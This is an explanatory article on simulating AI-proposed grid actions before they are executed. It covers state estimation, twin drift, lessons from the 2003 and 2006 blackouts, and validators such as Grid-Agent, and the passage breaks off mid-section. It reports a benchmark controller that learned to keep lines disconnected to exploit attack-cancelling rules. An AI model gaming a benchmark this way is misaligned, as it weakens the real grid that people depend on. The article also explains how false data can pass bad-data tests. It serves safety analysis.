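# Simulating AI-proposed actions before they reach critical infrastructure, and where simulation fails

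## What a simulation check is and what it is asked to prove

A simulation check runs one proposed action in a model of a system and accepts or rejects the action based on the result, before anyone carries it out on the live system, meaning the real infrastructure in service. Operators of power grids, water networks, railways and data networks use these checks because they cannot practise on the equipment that serves the public. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control the live system's physical processes and equipment, such as pumps, breakers and signals.

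Operators checked their own actions this way long before AI was involved. They routinely open and close circuit breakers to steer power around overloaded lines. According to Alliant Energy's *Topology Optimization Pilot* (2023), this happens every day across the territory of MISO, a large grid operator in the central United States. *Sensitivity Factors based Transmission Network Topology Control for Violation Relief* (2019) notes that the manual of PJM, another American grid operator, lists switching among the remedies for overloaded lines. Software that proposes the switching is a newer development.

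### One switching proposal, from suggestion to breaker

It may seem odd that opening a line could relieve an overload, since the grid then has one line fewer. But power spreads over every available path, and a line that feeds a bottleneck makes the bottleneck worse. Take it out and the flow shifts to parts of the network with room to spare. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, describe software that searches for such moves, now on trial with planners at two European transmission operators. The search is a genetic algorithm: it alters switching plans at random, scores them, keeps the best and alters those again. In one study case, a single time step from the congestion forecast for a past day, one of the surviving plans was about as simple as a plan can be. It opened one line and changed nothing else. (Strictly, it opened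 one "branch", a term that also covers transformers.)

That plan illustrates the six steps of a simulation check: proposal, copy of the current state, simulation, comparison with acceptance criteria, decision, and execution with monitoring.

The proposal has to name the exact switches in a form that a simulator can execute. A genetic algorithm is built to produce proposals in this form, but a language model has to learn it. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a language model to use a fixed grammar when it proposes which transmission lines to open, so that other software can parse and verify the plan before execution.

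Next, the simulator needs a copy of the grid as it will be when the line opens: which breakers are closed, how much each power station produces, and how much each town draws. Engineers call a model of a live system a digital twin if data from that system keep it up to date. The 872-branch model in this study served the same purpose a day ahead, so it contained a forecast of the grid's condition rather than measurements.

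The third step is the simulation. The model opens the line and calculates the power flow, meaning the steady voltages and line loadings for the given generation and demand. It then runs what engineers call the N-1 check, repeating the calculation for each of 365 possible failures, one at a time, because grid rules require the network to survive the loss of any single component.

The results then meet the acceptance criteria, the limits that a simulated result must respect for the action to pass. Westerbeck and colleagues measure overload as

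overload = sum over all branches of max(0, F − L),

where L is the branch's limit and F is the largest flow it carries in any of the failure cases. Before the switching, the total was 2,637 megawatts. With the one line open it was 1,416. The plan passed, because the criteria asked for an improvement: less overload than before, and no more overloaded branches. Planners deal with the rest afterwards by paying some power stations to produce more and others less, a measure known as redispatch.

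Other checks use absolute limits. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that changes a model grid and recalculates the power flow until every voltage lies between 0.95 and 1.05 of its nominal value and no line carries more than 100% of its rating. The line limit would have rejected the single-line plan if applied to the same 365 failure cases. A pass therefore means little unless one knows which limits the operator chose. The criteria can also be incomplete. EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry, holds that a reliable reconfiguration must not worsen overloads, instabilities or short-circuit limits, among other things. The automatic check at the two European operators covers only steady flows and voltages, so the people who receive the plan have to assess stability and short circuits themselves.

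Those people make the decision, which is the fifth step. The manual stage of choosing a switching plan lasts about 45 minutes in Germany and under 30 in Belgium. They may also prefer another plan from the list. A plan that opened two lines reduced the overload to 918 megawatts, and one that also split two substations reduced it to 905. Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to favour the simpler plan, because 13 megawatts barely exceeds the usual forecast error and every extra switching action carries a risk.

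The last step is execution with monitoring, in which someone opens the real breaker and checks whether the grid does what the model predicted. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that suggests switching actions and projects their effects. The operator confirms one, and the condition of the grid after the switching goes back into the monitor that started the process.

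### False passes and false alarms

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what a simulator predicts for an action and what the live system then does. A false pass is an action that the check accepts but that causes harm on the live system. A large prediction error can be harmless if it falls on a line with plenty of spare capacity. A false pass can occur even when the calculated flows are correct, if the harm comes through something that nobody simulated. For example, a plan could pass a check of steady flows and then set off an oscillation.

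The opposite error is rejecting a safe action, which is harder to notice because nothing happens afterwards. In the study case above, only 16.9% of the candidates that reached the full power-flow calculation passed it. A quarter failed because overloads were worse than the search's quick approximation had suggested, and rejecting these was presumably correct. Many others failed because the calculation did not converge, meaning it found no solution. Westerbeck and colleagues suspect that a large share of these would have led to voltage collapse. But a poor starting guess or faulty data can also prevent convergence, in which case the rejected switching plan may have been safe.

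The way a check divides up a plan also matters. On the second grid in the same study, every plan with just one line opening or one substation split failed, while some combinations cut the overload from 1,269 megawatts to 160, even though each move alone made matters worse. A check that required each move to pass separately would have rejected both parts of a good plan.

When a check wrongly rejects a switching action that would relieve congestion, the operator loses the savings. Westerbeck and colleagues report that managing congestion on the German grid cost €2.9 billion in 2024, only part of which better switching could save. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that simple switching strategies relieve 10 to 20% of line congestion, based on GridOptions, a tool that the Dutch operator TenneT uses on eight substations. Brattle's *Topology Optimization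 Case Studies* (2024) credits one reconfiguration with saving MISO $3.5 million in three weeks, but the report is a consultancy's collection of successes, so the figure is not evidence of the average saving. These savings are large enough that an operator cannot make a check safe simply by making it strict.

### Training, testing and checking

Simulators serve AI in infrastructure in three ways, and people often talk about them as if they were one.

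An AI can use the simulator to learn during training. Much of the work on grid switching uses a family of benchmarks called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), in which a controller must keep a simulated grid running through faults and changing weather. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) counts controllers that learned by trial and error among the effective ones on these benchmarks, but treats whether human operators can audit their recommendations as a separate problem. Training also depends on the quality of the grid model, which the Idaho National Laboratory white paper *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) lists as a challenge in its own right.

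A controller developed in a simulator can pick up habits that make sense only there. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*. Their L2RPN benchmark includes simulated attacks that disconnect lines, but its rules cancel an attack in any region where one of the attackable lines is already out of service. Their controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each region, which cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 over 764 scenarios. On a real grid this habit would reduce spare capacity, and they point out that an attacker free to choose another line could exploit the loss. Training that rewards survival in the same benchmark would favour the same habit, and developers might not notice it.

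After training an AI system and before deploying it, the developer tests the whole system in many scenarios and measures how often it succeeds. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller kept the grid running to the end in 189 of 208 unseen scenarios. It made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, but the slowest took 10.2 seconds. An operator would want to know both results, but could not use the success rate to determine whether a particular proposed action will succeed or fail.

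The third use, the subject here, answers that narrower question by simulating one particular action in the current state of one particular live system before anyone carries it out. Stewart and colleagues describe a hybrid in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based check verifies it. *Grid-Agent* (2025) divides the work the same way, but uses a language model. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller simulates each candidate action it ranks, followed by ten minutes of doing nothing, and compares the outcome with that of leaving the grid alone.

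Their figures give some idea of how much such a check helps. An existing optimiser acting alone completed 70 of the 764 scenarios, fewer than the 152 completed by a controller that did nothing. Most of its failures came from instructions that the generators could not carry out. The full controller, which uses the same optimiser's proposals only after checking them in simulation, completed 706. It has many other parts, so the check does not account for all of the improvement. The "real" grid in this benchmark is also a simulation with the same physics as the check, so the result shows what checking can do when the sim-to-real gap is close to zero, which is not the case for any live system.

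Testing still matters when every action gets its own check, because it shows how many bad proposals the check will have to catch. Let b be the share of proposals that are harmful and m the share of harmful ones that the check misses, and suppose it accepts every safe one. The harmful share among accepted proposals is then

bm / (bm + 1 − b).

How far an operator can trust a pass depends on how often the AI proposes harmful actions, as well as on how good the check is. If a check misses 5% of harmful actions and 1% of the AI's proposals are harmful, about one in every 2,000 accepted actions will be harmful. If 20% of the proposals are harmful, that rises to about one in 80. These percentages are invented for illustration; nobody has published such rates for a live grid.

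### Why operators cannot learn by trial and error

Infrastructure operators can seldom try an action on a small share of users and withdraw it if they complain, as a web company can with a new feature. Opening a power line immediately changes the flows on other lines, including those that serve people outside the test. If one of those lines overloads, its protection may disconnect it and push its load onto the rest. The L2RPN benchmark models this roughly: a line disconnects at once if its loading passes twice its limit, and after a little over 15 minutes if it stays above the limit by a smaller margin. In the second case, an operator has those minutes to correct a mistake. Other actions can't be undone, such as releasing treated water from a plant into the pipes that supply people's taps.

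Stewart and colleagues write that acting fast on AI, and even "failing fast", may help a country win a technological race, but that early adopters suffer the consequences of the failures. If the adopter runs a grid, they write, those consequences may include reduced safety or reliability.

AI adds to the work of a simulation check, first by increasing the number of proposals. The software that Westerbeck and colleagues describe scored 768,064 switching plans for one grid in three minutes, whereas human planners have 45 minutes to think of a few. The assistant described in 2023 took less than three seconds to make a recommendation. The supply of possible actions is also large. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) puts the theoretical number of configurations of a benchmark grid with 118 substations at 2 to the power of 532.

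A search also proposes different kinds of switching plans than planners do. Planners draw on experience, which acts as a check because they tend to choose what has worked before. A search has no bias toward familiar plans, so it can combine two moves that each look like a mistake, as it did on the grid where only combinations helped. Westerbeck and colleagues warn that extensive switching takes a grid away from the fully connected condition that its operators understand well and into less secure ones. Operators have little experience of those conditions, and the simulator has very probably seldom been compared with the real grid in them, so people depend most on the check where they have the least reason to be sure of it.

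Gartner's press release of 12 February, *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), predicts that this will happen by 2028. It recommends an override that only authorised operators can use, a full-scale digital twin of the systems that support critical infrastructure, and real-time monitoring with the ability to roll changes back. The release gives no probability, method or past case, and Gartner sells advice on the subject, so the prediction is a consultancy's opinion and not evidence that the event is likely.

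Gartner's recommendation is more useful than its forecast, but it mostly concerns testing, in the sense above, rather than checking individual actions. Gartner suggests using the twin to try out updates and configuration changes before deployment. Its example is a predictive model that mistakes ordinary demand for instability and cuts off whole regions. A test on the twin might expose that fault before the model went into service. A check on the individual order to cut the load might also prevent the outage, provided the twin did not get its estimate of demand from the same faulty model.

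The planner with the single-line proposal has the narrower problem of deciding whether to open a real line tomorrow, in whatever condition the grid is in by then. The check showed that in a model of tomorrow's forecast grid, with 365 failures tried one at a time, opening the line reduced the steady flows above the limits by a little under half. An operator needs to know what that pass justifies believing about the real grid.

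## Copying the live system into the simulator

A simulator tests an action on the grid its data describe. If the data show a breaker as closed when it is open, a pass is worthless even if the power flow calculation is flawless, because the simulated grid differs from the real one.

The copy needs every line, transformer and generator, its electrical characteristics, and the position of each switch. Engineers call this equipment and its connections the topology. The copy also needs settings, such as line ratings and the current at which a protection relay disconnects a line. The control system supplies the latest measurements of voltages, flows and generator output by polling the substations every few seconds or, in some places, every few minutes. Since a switching action may stay in force for hours, the copy also needs a forecast of demand, generation and outages for that period. In *Digital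 Twin + AI*, Choi, Jain and Zhang (2024) propose a control room that uses forecasts and outage schedules to estimate the grid's condition an hour ahead. Their slides describe a design and give no error figures.

Forecasts of which equipment will be in service can be badly wrong. The Ohio utility FirstEnergy prepared for the summer of 2003 with a study that assumed one large power station would be out of service and every transmission facility would be working. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on that summer's North American blackout, states that four of the area's generating units and a transformer were out by the time the trouble started.

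### State estimation

State estimation computes the most likely present condition of a network from incomplete and noisy measurements. A simulator needs this estimate instead of raw readings because meter errors mean the readings around a substation rarely add up, and many places have no meter.

The calculation starts with the list of measurements, z. The unknown is the state, x, which for a power grid consists of the voltage magnitude and voltage angle at every node. (The angle describes the timing of the alternating voltage relative to a reference node.) Once x and the topology are fixed, the laws of physics determine every flow, so one can write down a function h(x) that gives the readings perfect meters would show. Real readings differ from these by an error e:

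z = h(x) + e.

The estimator looks for the x that minimises the weighted sum of squared errors,

J(x) = sum over all measurements of (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of meter i's error. Dividing by the variance, σᵢ², gives precise meters more weight.

Suppose two meters read the flow on one line. The first shows 100 MW with a standard deviation of 1, and the second shows 106 MW with a standard deviation of 2. Here x is simply the flow, and J is smallest at

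x = (100/1 + 106/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 126.5 / 1.25 = 101.2 MW.

The first meter has four times the weight of the second, so the estimate lies four times closer to its reading.

The same calculation provides a test for bad data. At the estimate, J = 1.2²/1 + 4.8²/4 = 7.2. If the errors behave as assumed, J approximately follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns (*Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, 2026). With one degree of freedom, as here, J would exceed 6.63 in only 1% of cases. An operator who accepts 1% false alarms would therefore treat these two readings as suspect.

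To find the faulty meter, *JuliaGrid* (2025), an open-source software package, divides each meter's residual (the reading minus its estimated value) by the standard deviation expected for that residual. If the largest result reaches a threshold, the software removes that measurement. *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) uses the common threshold of three standard deviations. In the example, both meters score about 2.7, so neither reading is removed, and the test could not show which one was faulty anyway. That would take a third meter. With only one meter, the estimate would equal the reading, and J would be zero however wrong the reading was.

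All this assumes that h is right. If a line is open on the live system but closed in the model, h contains the wrong equations, and no weighting of the meters can correct for that.

### The estimator on 14 August 2003

In 2003 MISO was the reliability coordinator for FirstEnergy's area, responsible for spotting dangers to the regional grid and warning the utilities. It normally ran its state estimator every five minutes. It used the result in a contingency analysis, an N-1 check on the current state of the grid. MISO considered both tools still under development.

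At about 12:15 the estimator produced a solution with errors too large to accept. A line belonging to another utility was out of service, but the estimator did not yet receive that line's status automatically, so the model still included it. An analyst corrected the status by hand and had good results from both tools by 13:07. While troubleshooting, he had turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch.

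MISO staff discovered the omission around 14:40, but when they restored the trigger, the estimator failed to solve. By then a second line, Stuart–Atlanta, had touched a tree and tripped. It was in the area of the neighbouring coordinator, PJM, and the estimator had no automatic link to its status either. At 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the problem that the line was in service, and the engineer spent about twenty minutes trying to solve a model that included it. A call to PJM established that the line was out of service. The contingency analysis succeeded at 15:41, and it and the estimator were back in full automatic operation by 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

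The Task Force found that losing Stuart–Atlanta had no significant effect on flows in FirstEnergy's area. The line mattered to the blackout only because its wrong status in the copy stopped the estimator, which disabled the check for the whole region.

The investigators later reconstructed what MISO could have known. They adjusted a model of the entire eastern grid until it matched recordings at more than 1,500 locations, which took thousands of hours, and then simulated over 800 possible failures. Just before FirstEnergy's Harding–Chamberlin line tripped at 15:05:41, the grid could have survived any one of them. Afterward, losing either the Hanna–Juniper line or the Perry nuclear unit would have pushed lines past their emergency limits. The rules gave operators 30 minutes to make the grid secure again, but neither FirstEnergy's control room nor MISO's knew the line was out, and nobody had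 started when Hanna–Juniper tripped at 15:32. FirstEnergy's alarm software had stopped working shortly after 14:14. MISO received the signals from the breakers, but its software did not yet translate them into the loss of a line, and its staff found the outage in a log that evening.

It is hard to say how much a working estimator would have changed. FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analyses of its own, and its operators dismissed several telephone warnings. The official report also mentions several hundred violations in MISO's contingency analysis at around 15:00, some of them on FirstEnergy's grid, and finds no sign that MISO addressed them. This passage is difficult to reconcile with the rest of the report.

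An estimator that fails to solve at least alerts its users that something is wrong. Another MISO tool, which monitored selected groups of lines, kept producing results after 15:05 with Harding–Chamberlin still in its model, so it predicted that losing Hanna–Juniper would cause no overload. In FirstEnergy's control room, the paper charts kept scrolling after the servers went down, but the pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading. The Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed. Such errors are the most dangerous for a simulation check, because a pass based on stale data looks the same as one based on current data.

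### Errors that better estimation does not cure

The Harding–Chamberlin line was carrying 44% of its rated load when it tripped because a tree had grown too close to it. Even a perfect estimate of the flows would have shown a lightly loaded line, and the check would have compared the flow with a rating the line could no longer meet.

Protection settings also leave no trace in the measurements until a relay acts. On 4 November 2006, a disturbance that began in northern Germany split the continental European grid into three parts and interrupted supply to more than 15 million households. *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, from UCTE, the association of the continent's transmission operators, describes a heavily loaded line between the grids of two German operators, E.ON Netz and RWE. The relay at RWE's end would trip the line at 2,100 amperes, and the one at E.ON's end at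 3,000. E.ON said its dispatchers did not know the lower value, while RWE said it had supplied that value, most recently in September 2003. Either way, the dispatchers judged the line without the limit that applied. A technician who adjusts a relay on site and doesn't record the change creates the same error.

Rooftop solar panels and private generators cause a different problem, because a substation meter usually records demand minus the generation behind it. A district that uses 800 MW and generates 300 MW produces the same reading as one that uses 500 MW and generates nothing. The estimate of present flows is correct in both cases, but a simulation of a fault may be wrong. If the fault disconnects the panels, the first district suddenly draws 300 MW more from the grid. In 2006 most European operators had no real-time data on generators connected to local distribution grids. When the European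 grid split that year, its western part was about 9,000 MW short, and it then lost a further 10,900 MW of generation. UCTE recommended that operators receive data on such generators at least once a minute. In 2024 Choi and colleagues still described distribution grids as lacking measurement, and the inquiry into Spain's 2025 blackout found that the gap in data persists.

Liu (2026), in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*, notes that a twin can include models of consumers who also produce power. Such a model relies on assumptions about what the grid operator cannot see, and someone then has to test them. Water engineers likewise have to assume and test the roughness of old pipes.

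An attacker can also corrupt the copy. In the two-meter example, adding 10 MW to both readings moves the estimate from 101.2 to 111.2 MW but leaves J at exactly 7.2, because the bad-data test measures only whether the readings agree with one another. On a full grid, the attacker has to change many readings in proportions that fit h, which requires some knowledge of the topology and the line characteristics. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) argues that the weakness extends beyond the chi-squared test to other methods that look for inconsistent measurements. A simulator that uses the same false data as the AI will confirm the AI's mistake, so protection has to come from a source the attacker does not control, such as a separate meter or a call to the substation.

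### How far twins drift

Equipment wears and networks change, so a copy that was accurate at first becomes less accurate over time. Recent research on this drift mostly introduces the errors artificially, which shows how a given error affects decisions but not how large the errors are in copies that operators actually use.

*BALLAST* (2026), which uses a twin to screen actions in an industrial control system, altered the pump and valve parameters inside the twin while leaving the simulated plant unchanged. The model needed retraining when drift exceeded about 15%. Its developers estimate that retraining would take two to four days, but they have not measured it. In work on mobile networks, *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) generated both the "live" network and its twin from one model and gave the twin a wrong value for the transmission power of neighbouring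 cells. The network and twin therefore differ only in the way the experimenters chose, which makes the results easy to interpret but doesn't show what errors a twin would have in the field.

*Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) degrades a building twin's sensor data and compares the twin's decisions with those made from the true values. It also cites an experiment by Koo and Yoon on a heating and ventilation control loop in operation, where better synchronisation reduced the twin's error. Koo and Yoon's experiment is closer to the evidence an operator needs, but a ventilation loop is much smaller than a regional grid.

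A twin can also be wrong for part of the time and accurate for the rest. *OpenTwin* (2026) derives an upper bound on the share of time that a mobile-network twin spends out of step with the network. Leaving aside a correction term, the bound is

(D + T) / C,

where D is the average delay before the software detects a change, T the time it needs to resynchronise the twin, and C the average time between changes. With invented figures of 5 minutes for detection, 15 for resynchronisation and four hours between changes, the twin could be out of date for up to about 8% of the time. Actions checked during those periods would be checked against the wrong network. They may well be a larger share than 8% of all actions, since a change in the network is often what prompts someone to propose one.

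Operators could measure the drift themselves. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) recommends running the same test on the real network and the twin at the same time, after fixing the tolerances and the rules for discarding failed runs. A grid operator cannot cause a fault as a test, but it can compare the flow that the simulator predicted for each routine switching action with the flow that followed, at no extra risk.

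### Between the check and the switch

Even an exact copy describes the grid at one moment, but the operator acts later. The European disturbance of 2006 shows what can happen in between. A shipyard had asked E.ON Netz to disconnect a double line across the river Ems at 01:00 on 5 November so that a cruise ship could pass. E.ON and its two neighbours, RWE and the Dutch operator TenneT, studied the plan and found that the grid would be heavily loaded but secure. They also agreed to reduce the power trade between E.ON's area and the Netherlands for those hours.

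On 3 November the shipyard asked to bring the disconnection forward by three hours, and E.ON provisionally agreed. (One chapter of UCTE's report mentions a new analysis behind this decision, but another mentions only a judgement from experience.) E.ON told its neighbours at 19:00 on 4 November, too late to reduce the trade for the new time. The forecast file it had sent to other European operators did not show the line as open. RWE ran an N-1 check at 21:30 and found its own grid secure, but the check did not cover failures inside E.ON's grid. E.ON calculated the present flows and assumed, without calculating it, that the grid would survive a further failure. It opened the line at 21:38.

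The investigators later ran the missing calculation on a snapshot of the grid from 21:30. With the Ems line open, the loss of either of two other lines would have pushed the current on the line between E.ON and RWE past 2,100 amperes and tripped that line at once. A check in the last minutes before the switching could have stopped the action, provided the copy contained RWE's relay setting. If the copy had used E.ON's limit of 3,000 amperes instead, the action might have passed the same check.

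A re-check immediately before execution repeats the simulation on the newest state estimate. For a plan made a day ahead, this replaces the forecast with measurements. The software should withhold the command if the action now fails in the simulation or if the estimator has no recent valid solution, as at MISO for most of the afternoon of the 2003 blackout. The re-check guards against what programmers call a "time of check to time of use" fault, in which a program verifies a condition but acts after the condition has changed.

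Some delay always remains, so each approval also needs an expiry time based on how much room the simulation found and how fast conditions change. Between 22:02 and 22:10 on the evening of the European disturbance, the flow on the line between E.ON and RWE rose by about 130 MW, mainly because power schedules routinely change around the hour. An approval that relied on 130 MW of spare capacity there would have been out of date after eight minutes.

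A time limit alone is not enough, because some changes are sudden. A five-minute approval issued in Ohio at 15:04 on 14 August 2003 would have relied on the wrong grid topology for most of that time. Approvals should therefore also expire when a relevant line, generator or breaker changes status, which again requires the copy to register the change. American operators missed such a change that day. When the utility AEP asked PJM at 15:35 to arrange 350 MW of relief for an overloaded line, neither knew that the Hanna–Juniper line had tripped three minutes earlier. The overloaded line tripped at 15:41, while they were still discussing the request.

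Short expiry times force operators to repeat checks when they are busiest and may be tempted to skip them. At 22:10 in Germany, E.ON's dispatchers connected two sections of a substation to relieve the line to RWE. They were in a hurry and did not run a power flow calculation. They expected the current to fall by about 80 amperes, but it rose by 67, according to later simulations, and the line tripped.

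## Checking a power-grid action step by step

An operator can choose which breakers to close but not where the power then flows. Even experienced dispatchers guess the flow wrong, as E.ON's did at 22:10. A power flow calculation shows where the power would go without changing anything on the grid.

### What a power flow calculates

The calculation treats the grid as a set of buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. A bus cannot store energy, so the power that enters it must equal the power that leaves. In an alternating-current grid, both active and reactive power must balance. Active power, measured in megawatts, does the work that customers pay for. Reactive power, measured in megavars, moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment. It delivers no energy on average, but it uses some of the lines' capacity and strongly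 affects voltage.

For bus i, the two balance equations are

Pᵢ = Vᵢ × sum over all j of Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Qᵢ = Vᵢ × sum over all j of Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) − Bᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

P and Q are the active and reactive power that generators put in at the bus, minus what customers take out. V is the voltage magnitude and θ the voltage angle. G and B come from the electrical characteristics of the lines.

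Each bus therefore has four quantities. The engineer supplies two and the solver finds the others. The engineer supplies P and Q for a town, and usually P and V for a power station, because the station's controls hold the voltage steady. One station, at the "slack bus", has no fixed output and covers the remaining demand, including the energy that the lines lose as heat.

No formula gives the answer directly, because the unknowns multiply one another and appear inside sines and cosines. The solver starts from a guess, measures how far each bus is out of balance, corrects the guess and repeats. In an example run in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, the solver took four rounds on a 14-bus test network.

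The same paper shows why a language model should leave this work to a solver. In its experiment, three models tried to solve standard test networks from the data without any tools. GPT-5.5's average error in the line flows was about 3 MW on the 14-bus network and 99 MW on a 118-bus one. On the larger network, the flows it reported were out of balance by an average of 83 MW per bus. When the model could call a solver, the error fell to 0.0025 MW. The same solver produced the reference answers, so a small error was expected, but it does show that the model passed the numbers on correctly.

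An operator compares the results with thermal and voltage limits. Current heats a line and makes it expand and sag, so each line has a rating that its flow should not exceed. Voltages usually have to stay within about 5% of their nominal value. Many operators accept looser limits for the first minutes after a failure, because a line takes time to heat up. The N-1 check, which removes one component at a time, can use those looser limits.

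### Two plans on three buses

A simpler, linear version of the equations fits on one page and keeps the way power divides among paths. It assumes that every voltage is at its nominal value, that lines have no resistance and that the angle differences are small. Reactive power drops out, and the flow from bus i to bus j becomes

Fᵢⱼ = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ,

where x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current.

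Take three buses, with a line of equal reactance between each pair. Customers at bus 3 draw 150 MW, and a generator at bus 1 supplies all of it. Line 1–3 has a rating of 90 MW and the other two lines have ratings of 120 MW. If we choose units in which x = 1 and set the angle at bus 3 to zero, the balances at buses 1 and 2 are

(θ₁ − θ₂) + θ₁ = 150

(θ₂ − θ₁) + θ₂ = 0.

The solution is θ₁ = 100 and θ₂ = 50. Line 1–3 carries 100 MW, which is 10 MW over its limit, and the other lines carry 50 MW each. The direct route has half the reactance of the detour through bus 2, so it takes twice the flow.

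Suppose an AI proposes two remedies. Plan A moves 45 MW of generation from bus 1 to bus 2. The right-hand sides of the equations become 105 and 45, which gives θ₁ = 85 and θ₂ = 65. Plan B leaves the generator where it is and discharges 60 MW from a battery at bus 3, so the lines have to deliver only 90 MW.

| Situation | Line 1–3 (rating 90) | Line 1–2 (rating 120) | Line 2–3 (rating 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
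| No action, all lines in service | **100** | 50 | 50 |
| Plan A, all lines in service | 85 | 20 | 65 |
| Plan A, line 1–3 lost | – | 105 | **150** |
| Plan A, line 1–2 lost | **105** | – | 45 |
| Plan A, line 2–3 lost | **150** | 45 | – |
| Plan B, all lines in service | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Plan B, line 1–3 lost | – | 90 | 90 |
| Plan B, line 1–2 lost | 90 | – | 0 |
| Plan B, line 2–3 lost | 90 | 0 | – |

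*Flows in MW; bold marks an overload.*

Plan A passes a check of the intact network. If line 1–3 then fails, all 150 MW has to reach bus 3 over line 2–3, which can carry only 120 MW. If either of the other two lines fails instead, line 1–3 overloads. Plan B keeps the remaining lines within their ratings after any single line fails.

Whether Plan A passes still depends on the acceptance criteria. The plan lowers the total overload, as Westerbeck and colleagues measure it, from 120 MW to 90 MW and reduces the number of overloaded lines from three to two. It would pass a check that requires only an improvement, but not one that requires a secure grid.

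Plan B passes with no margin. In two of the failure cases, line 1–3 carries exactly its rating, so one more megawatt of demand would overload it. The linear version also counts only active power, but a real rating applies to active and reactive power together, √(P² + Q²). With 90 MW and 20 megavars, the line would carry 92.2 megavolt-amperes (MVA), and if its rating is 90 MVA, the plan would fail under the full equations. The table also covers only the loss of lines, but the battery can fail too. If it trips and the generator makes up the difference, line 1–3 is back at 100 MW.

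The linear version assumes normal voltages, so it cannot show whether the voltage at bus 3 sags when all its power arrives by the long route. Neither version shows whether the generators stay in step in the seconds after a line fails, because both assume that the grid has already settled. Checking this kind of stability takes a dynamic simulation. Neither version accounts for how long the battery lasts, either. If the battery stores 120 megawatt-hours, it can deliver 60 MW for two hours, so if demand stays high for three, the overload returns in the third hour.

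### Grid-Agent and its validator

*Grid-Agent*, which engineers at the University of Toronto and Concordia University published in August 2025, runs this kind of check in a loop with a language model. One component reads the network and lists its violations. The language model acts as the planner and receives the list and the actions it may take: open or close a switch, add a battery, or cut some customers' load. Its instructions are to prefer them in that order and to reply only with commands that a program can execute.

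The executor first tests whether each command is well formed and whether the power flow still has a solution. It then applies the plan to a sandboxed copy of the network. The validator recalculates the power flow and looks for violations that remain and for new ones elsewhere. If the plan made things worse or brought no improvement, the software restores the copy and the planner tries again. (The paper describes this rollback in its text, but the published pseudocode has no such step, so exactly when it happens is unclear.)

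Rollback restores a file, but reclosing a breaker on a live grid does not bring back a line that overloaded and tripped while the breaker was open. So rollback makes the search for a plan safer, but it doesn't make a mistaken action any easier to undo once it has been executed.

The validator checks for three kinds of violation: a voltage outside its range, a line loaded above its rating, and a bus with no connection to the main grid. It finds them by calculating the steady-state power flow of the network after the plan is carried out. According to the paper, the validator ensures stability, but the paper describes no N-1 check, dynamic simulation, short-circuit calculation or model of protection relays. A validator that checked only for these three violations would accept Plan A.

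The missing N-1 check matters most for the 30-bus network, the only one of the three test networks that is a transmission grid, where the N-1 rule is a basic requirement. The other two are local distribution grids, where a single route often supplies a whole street, so losing a line cuts people off under any plan.

Grid-Agent's equations limit how much power a battery can deliver but not how much energy it holds, so a plan can pass even if it relies on a battery that would be empty in ten minutes. Grid-Agent's planner may also choose where to put the batteries. That works when planning next year's grid, but a dispatcher with an overloaded line has to use the batteries that are already there.

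In the tests, a script created up to 29 violations at once. Six language models from Google and OpenAI each served as the planner. Four of them, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, cleared every violation in every scenario. The two smallest managed 63% and 44%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the fastest, averaging under six seconds.

These figures rank language models against one another. *Grid-Agent* claims better results than "baseline approaches" and traditional methods, but its experiments include no conventional optimiser, and it leaves that comparison to future work. The omission matters because the problems are small. The networks have three, nine and eight controllable elements. If each element were a simple switch, nine of them would give 512 combinations, few enough for an ordinary program to simulate them all. Batteries and load cuts add finer choices, but optimisers have handled such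 choices for decades. The results show that a language model can find a plan that satisfies a power flow check on a small network. They don't show whether it finds better plans than existing software, or finds them faster. The paper describes the system as an exploration, not ready for production.

### GridDebugAgent and Grid-Mind

GridDebugAgent is the agent from the first section that adjusts a model grid until it is within limits. Its developers tested it on 39 cases on networks of 14, 30 and 57 buses, including line outages, equipment failures and cases where the power flow had no solution. Using GPT-4o, it fully repaired 17 of them and cut total violations from 497 to 237. It fully repaired fewer cases as the networks grew, from 8 of 13 on the smallest to 3 of 13 on the largest. In four cases on the largest network, the power flow still had no solution at the end.

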